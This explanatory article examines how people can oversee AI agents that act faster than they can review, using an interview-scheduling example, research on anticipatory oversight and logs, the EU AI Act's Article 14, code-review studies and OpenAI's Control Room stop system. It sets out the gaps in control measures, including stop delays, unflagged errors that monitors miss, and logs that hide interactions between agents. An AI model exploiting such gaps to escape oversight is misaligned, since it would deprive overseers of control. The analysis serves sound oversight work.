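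## Can people oversee AI agents that act faster than they can review?

People can't usefully check every action of a fast AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking many actions of its own, such as running code or using websites. But they can decide in advance what it may do, keep the most consequential actions for themselves, and stop it when something goes wrong. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from software companies, and it is a better measure of how much people review than of how much harm they prevent.

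### What approving every step would take

Suppose an employer has an agent arrange interviews for 60 shortlisted applicants. For each one, it takes ten actions, such as checking a nursing licence in a public register, comparing calendars, booking a room and sending an invitation. If each action takes two seconds, the agent finishes all 600 in 20 minutes. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds approving each action needs five hours, and might as well arrange the interviews by hand. If the agent doesn't wait for approval, the recruiter will have reviewed 40 of the 600 actions by the time it finishes.

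Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much. Suppose one action in 200 is wrong, so the task's 600 actions include three errors. A recruiter who catches 40% of errors and wrongly blocks 1% of correct actions would prevent about one error and block about six correct actions. To prevent as many errors as correct actions blocked, the recruiter's catch rate would have to be 199 times the rate of wrong blocks. The errors still matter, because an agent that is right 99.5% of the time has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 600 actions if its errors are independent.

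Some harms show up only across many actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The research leader could have approved each refusal and still object to the overall result.

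An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo than a bad recommendation, which has no effect until somebody acts on it. If an agent sends an applicant's medical details to the wrong person, that person may have read them by the time a recruiter notices.

### What each option gives up

| Option | With the interview agent | What the employer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of selected actions | A recruiter approves only the 60 invitations, which takes 30 minutes | A check on the other 540 actions |
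| Limits fixed in advance | The agent has no access to medical files and can't withdraw an invitation | Sensible exceptions, and protection from harms nobody foresaw |
| Alerts | The agent stops and calls a recruiter if a licence doesn't match | Protection from problems that trigger no alert |
| Review afterwards | A recruiter looks for patterns in a month of bookings | The chance to help applicants already affected |
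| Central stop | One command halts all the employer's agents | Unfinished work, including work that was going well |

Employers can combine these approaches. It makes sense to require approval for the actions that are hardest to reverse, and some actions can be made easier to reverse. If the software holds all 60 invitations for an hour before sending them, the recruiter can read them together and notice that every applicant with a foreign licence has a late slot.

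The law sometimes requires human involvement in each decision, however fast an agent can act. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, an agent that rejects applicants needs meaningful human involvement in each rejection unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues want people to do more of the work before the agent starts, which they call anticipatory oversight. The person who delegates the task writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the interview agent, it might include:

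- **Purposes:** arrange all the interviews within two weeks, but put applicants' needs before speed.
- **Boundaries:** the agent may book rooms and send invitations, but may not cancel an interview.
- **Considerations:** people who care for children or work shifts should have a fair choice of times. The agent weighs such reasons where the rules don't settle a case.
- **Escalation triggers:** hand over to a recruiter if an applicant asks for an adjustment because of a disability.

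The agent then works within this agenda. Afterwards, the recruiter reviews the work as a whole and revises the agenda. For example, the recruiter might find that the agent gave the best slots to whoever replied first, leaving nurses on night shifts with the rest. The recruiter may not have thought about this before seeing it happen, so Baum and colleagues expect the agenda to improve through repeated use.

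A manager who delegates to a human assistant also sets goals and checks the results. But the assistant learns a great deal from colleagues, and the manager can ask whether the assistant understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't be relied on to learn this way, so people have to write down what they would normally leave unsaid.

For this to work, the software must let people express reasons with exceptions, not only flat rules. It must also keep records that let them compare a long series of actions with the agenda, and apply revisions quickly, without retraining the whole system.

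On this account, the person who set the agenda owes an explanation for any harm their role required them to guard against, even if the agenda was sensible and nobody could have foreseen the harm. That person doesn't necessarily deserve blame. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, its provider owes an explanation too. This is fairer than making the nearest employee a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame, though it doesn't settle who pays compensation.

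Nobody has yet tested whether anticipatory oversight reduces harm. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could end up being kept only for show, and that a person without enough time for inspections will fail at oversight even with good software. Their account covers only one person in charge of one or more agents, not agents from several companies negotiating with each other. They think current agents probably don't meet the three conditions, and that organisations should put off high-risk uses until agents do.

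### Does Article 14 fit agents?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to monitor, interpret, override and stop a high-risk system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. People would need to understand what the agent is doing in real time and have the technical means to halt or reverse its actions.

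An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has specified what should trigger it, which is difficult when the agent keeps meeting new situations. People can undo an agent's actions only if there is a safe earlier state to return to. For example, an employer can restore yesterday's calendar but cannot make a file confidential again after the agent has sent it out.

Gardhouse and colleagues also point to a lack of information. The company selling an agent has to explain the agent's limits, but often builds it on another company's general-purpose model. The Act doesn't require that model's developer to disclose enough about how the model behaves for such close oversight.

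Their criticism of the rules for deployers is less convincing. They say providers must specify oversight measures but deployers don't clearly have to carry them out. But deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so an authority could reasonably treat a measure in those instructions as binding.

Baum and colleagues are more optimistic about Article 14. They think readable records would help people monitor an agent, and escalation triggers would bring them in to override or stop it. The article also lets oversight vary with a system's autonomy and context, which leaves room for limits set in advance. Both groups agree that watching each action isn't enough, and they differ mainly on how broadly the existing text can be interpreted. Employers risk becoming providers, with a provider's duties, if writing a detailed agenda counts as a substantial modification of the system. Baum and colleagues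 leave open whether it does.

Many agents aren't high-risk systems, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them. An agent that only books interview rooms may be one example.

### Can the log answer the question?

If people can't watch an agent live, they depend on its records. Suppose an agent sends an interview invitation that discloses an applicant's disability to the whole panel. She complains, and a court asks whether anybody could have stopped it. If the log entry is only "14:03:07, message sent, permitted", the court can tell that the agent sent the message, but not whether a recruiter was on duty with the authority and time to block it.

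Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can answer such a question only if it labels events in the terms the law uses, for example by marking a message as containing health data. The record must also include the relation the question depends on, such as who had authority at that moment and how long the software held the message before sending it.

Logs are especially likely to miss how agents interact. One agent might have permission to read requests for disability adjustments so it can book accessible rooms, while another has permission to write the summaries recruiters use to compare applicants. If an applicant suspects that her disability counted against her, a plain log shows that one agent read her request and the other wrote a summary, but not whether the information passed between them. Making the log tamper-proof or adding more entries of the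 same kind wouldn't help.

Janssen claims only that these elements are necessary. A record can have the right structure and still be incomplete or false. The argument also doesn't cover fairness, which concerns a pattern across many decisions. Janssen plans to give expert panels different kinds of records and compare how many questions they answer correctly, but has not reported results.

### What happened to code review

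Software companies provide the best evidence of what happens when agents produce more than people can check. A developer submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it goes into the product. The system records each step.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They had done so by April 2026. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

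| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were roughly 310 at the end, and the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

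The study found no sharp drop in code quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews may not have been catching much. Faults may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues could not measure security incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. The study covered one company with generous AI budgets, so others may fare differently.

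Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI code from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, a second person reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI. For the contributors it calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so they don't explain the whole gap.

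Some companies have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This is weak evidence of oversight, because the figure measures whether people took part in the work, not whether anyone checked the result. A developer who types one instruction has steered the change, even if they accept the result without reviewing it.

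### Stopping an agent within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection for its models, from isolating them during research to monitoring them after release. One is a central stop for research work, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job asks the model for output, the software checks the job's permission and refuses. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This is a good design because the models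 can't keep running while the stop function is broken.

The 35 seconds cover only the last stage of an intervention, after a person or an automated system has noticed the problem and decided to act. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave staff 30 minutes after an alert to rule out a problem or else pause the activity. At two seconds per action, an agent could take about 17 actions in 35 seconds and 900 in 30 minutes. OpenAI's monitors can pause activity in serious cases without a person, which shortens the delay if the monitors detect the problem.

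The figure also doesn't cover repairing damage. Cutting off the model prevents new instructions, but it doesn't recall messages already sent, and a program the agent has started could keep running. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, while the company's services for customers have separate arrangements, so an employer would need to ask its own supplier how fast an agent can be stopped and what happens to half-finished work.

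### Letting AI do part of the reviewing

Only another machine can read 600 actions in 20 minutes. Suppose a monitoring model checks the interview agent and flags 12 actions, including two of the three errors. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each flagged action needs 24 minutes instead of five hours. One in six flagged actions is an error, so to block at least as many errors as correct actions, the recruiter must block errors at only five times the rate of correct actions, instead of 199 times.

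The monitor misses the third error, and the recruiter is unlikely to find it by spot checks. It is one of 588 unflagged actions, and the recruiter would have to read half of those for an even chance of seeing it. Planting known errors is a more practical way to find out what the monitor misses. Running the monitor on a different model from the agent's should also help, since it is less likely to make the same mistakes.

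However, AI review doesn't necessarily make it easier for people to keep up. Developers surveyed for *Level Up!* said it improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up, and some worried about relying on it too much. Teams that were already overwhelmed may have been the first to adopt it, so the survey doesn't show that AI review fails to help. AI review also costs money. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

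Article 14 requires a human overseer for high-risk systems, and a monitoring model can assist that person but not replace them. The recruiter still has to set the agent's limits, decide the cases it hands over, check the monitor, and explain the outcome to an applicant who complains.

The employer also has to match the number of agents to the people available. At 24 minutes per task, one recruiter can handle the alerts from 20 tasks in an eight-hour day. If the employer runs 40 tasks a day, it needs a second recruiter or has to make the agents wait. Otherwise half of the alerts will go unread.
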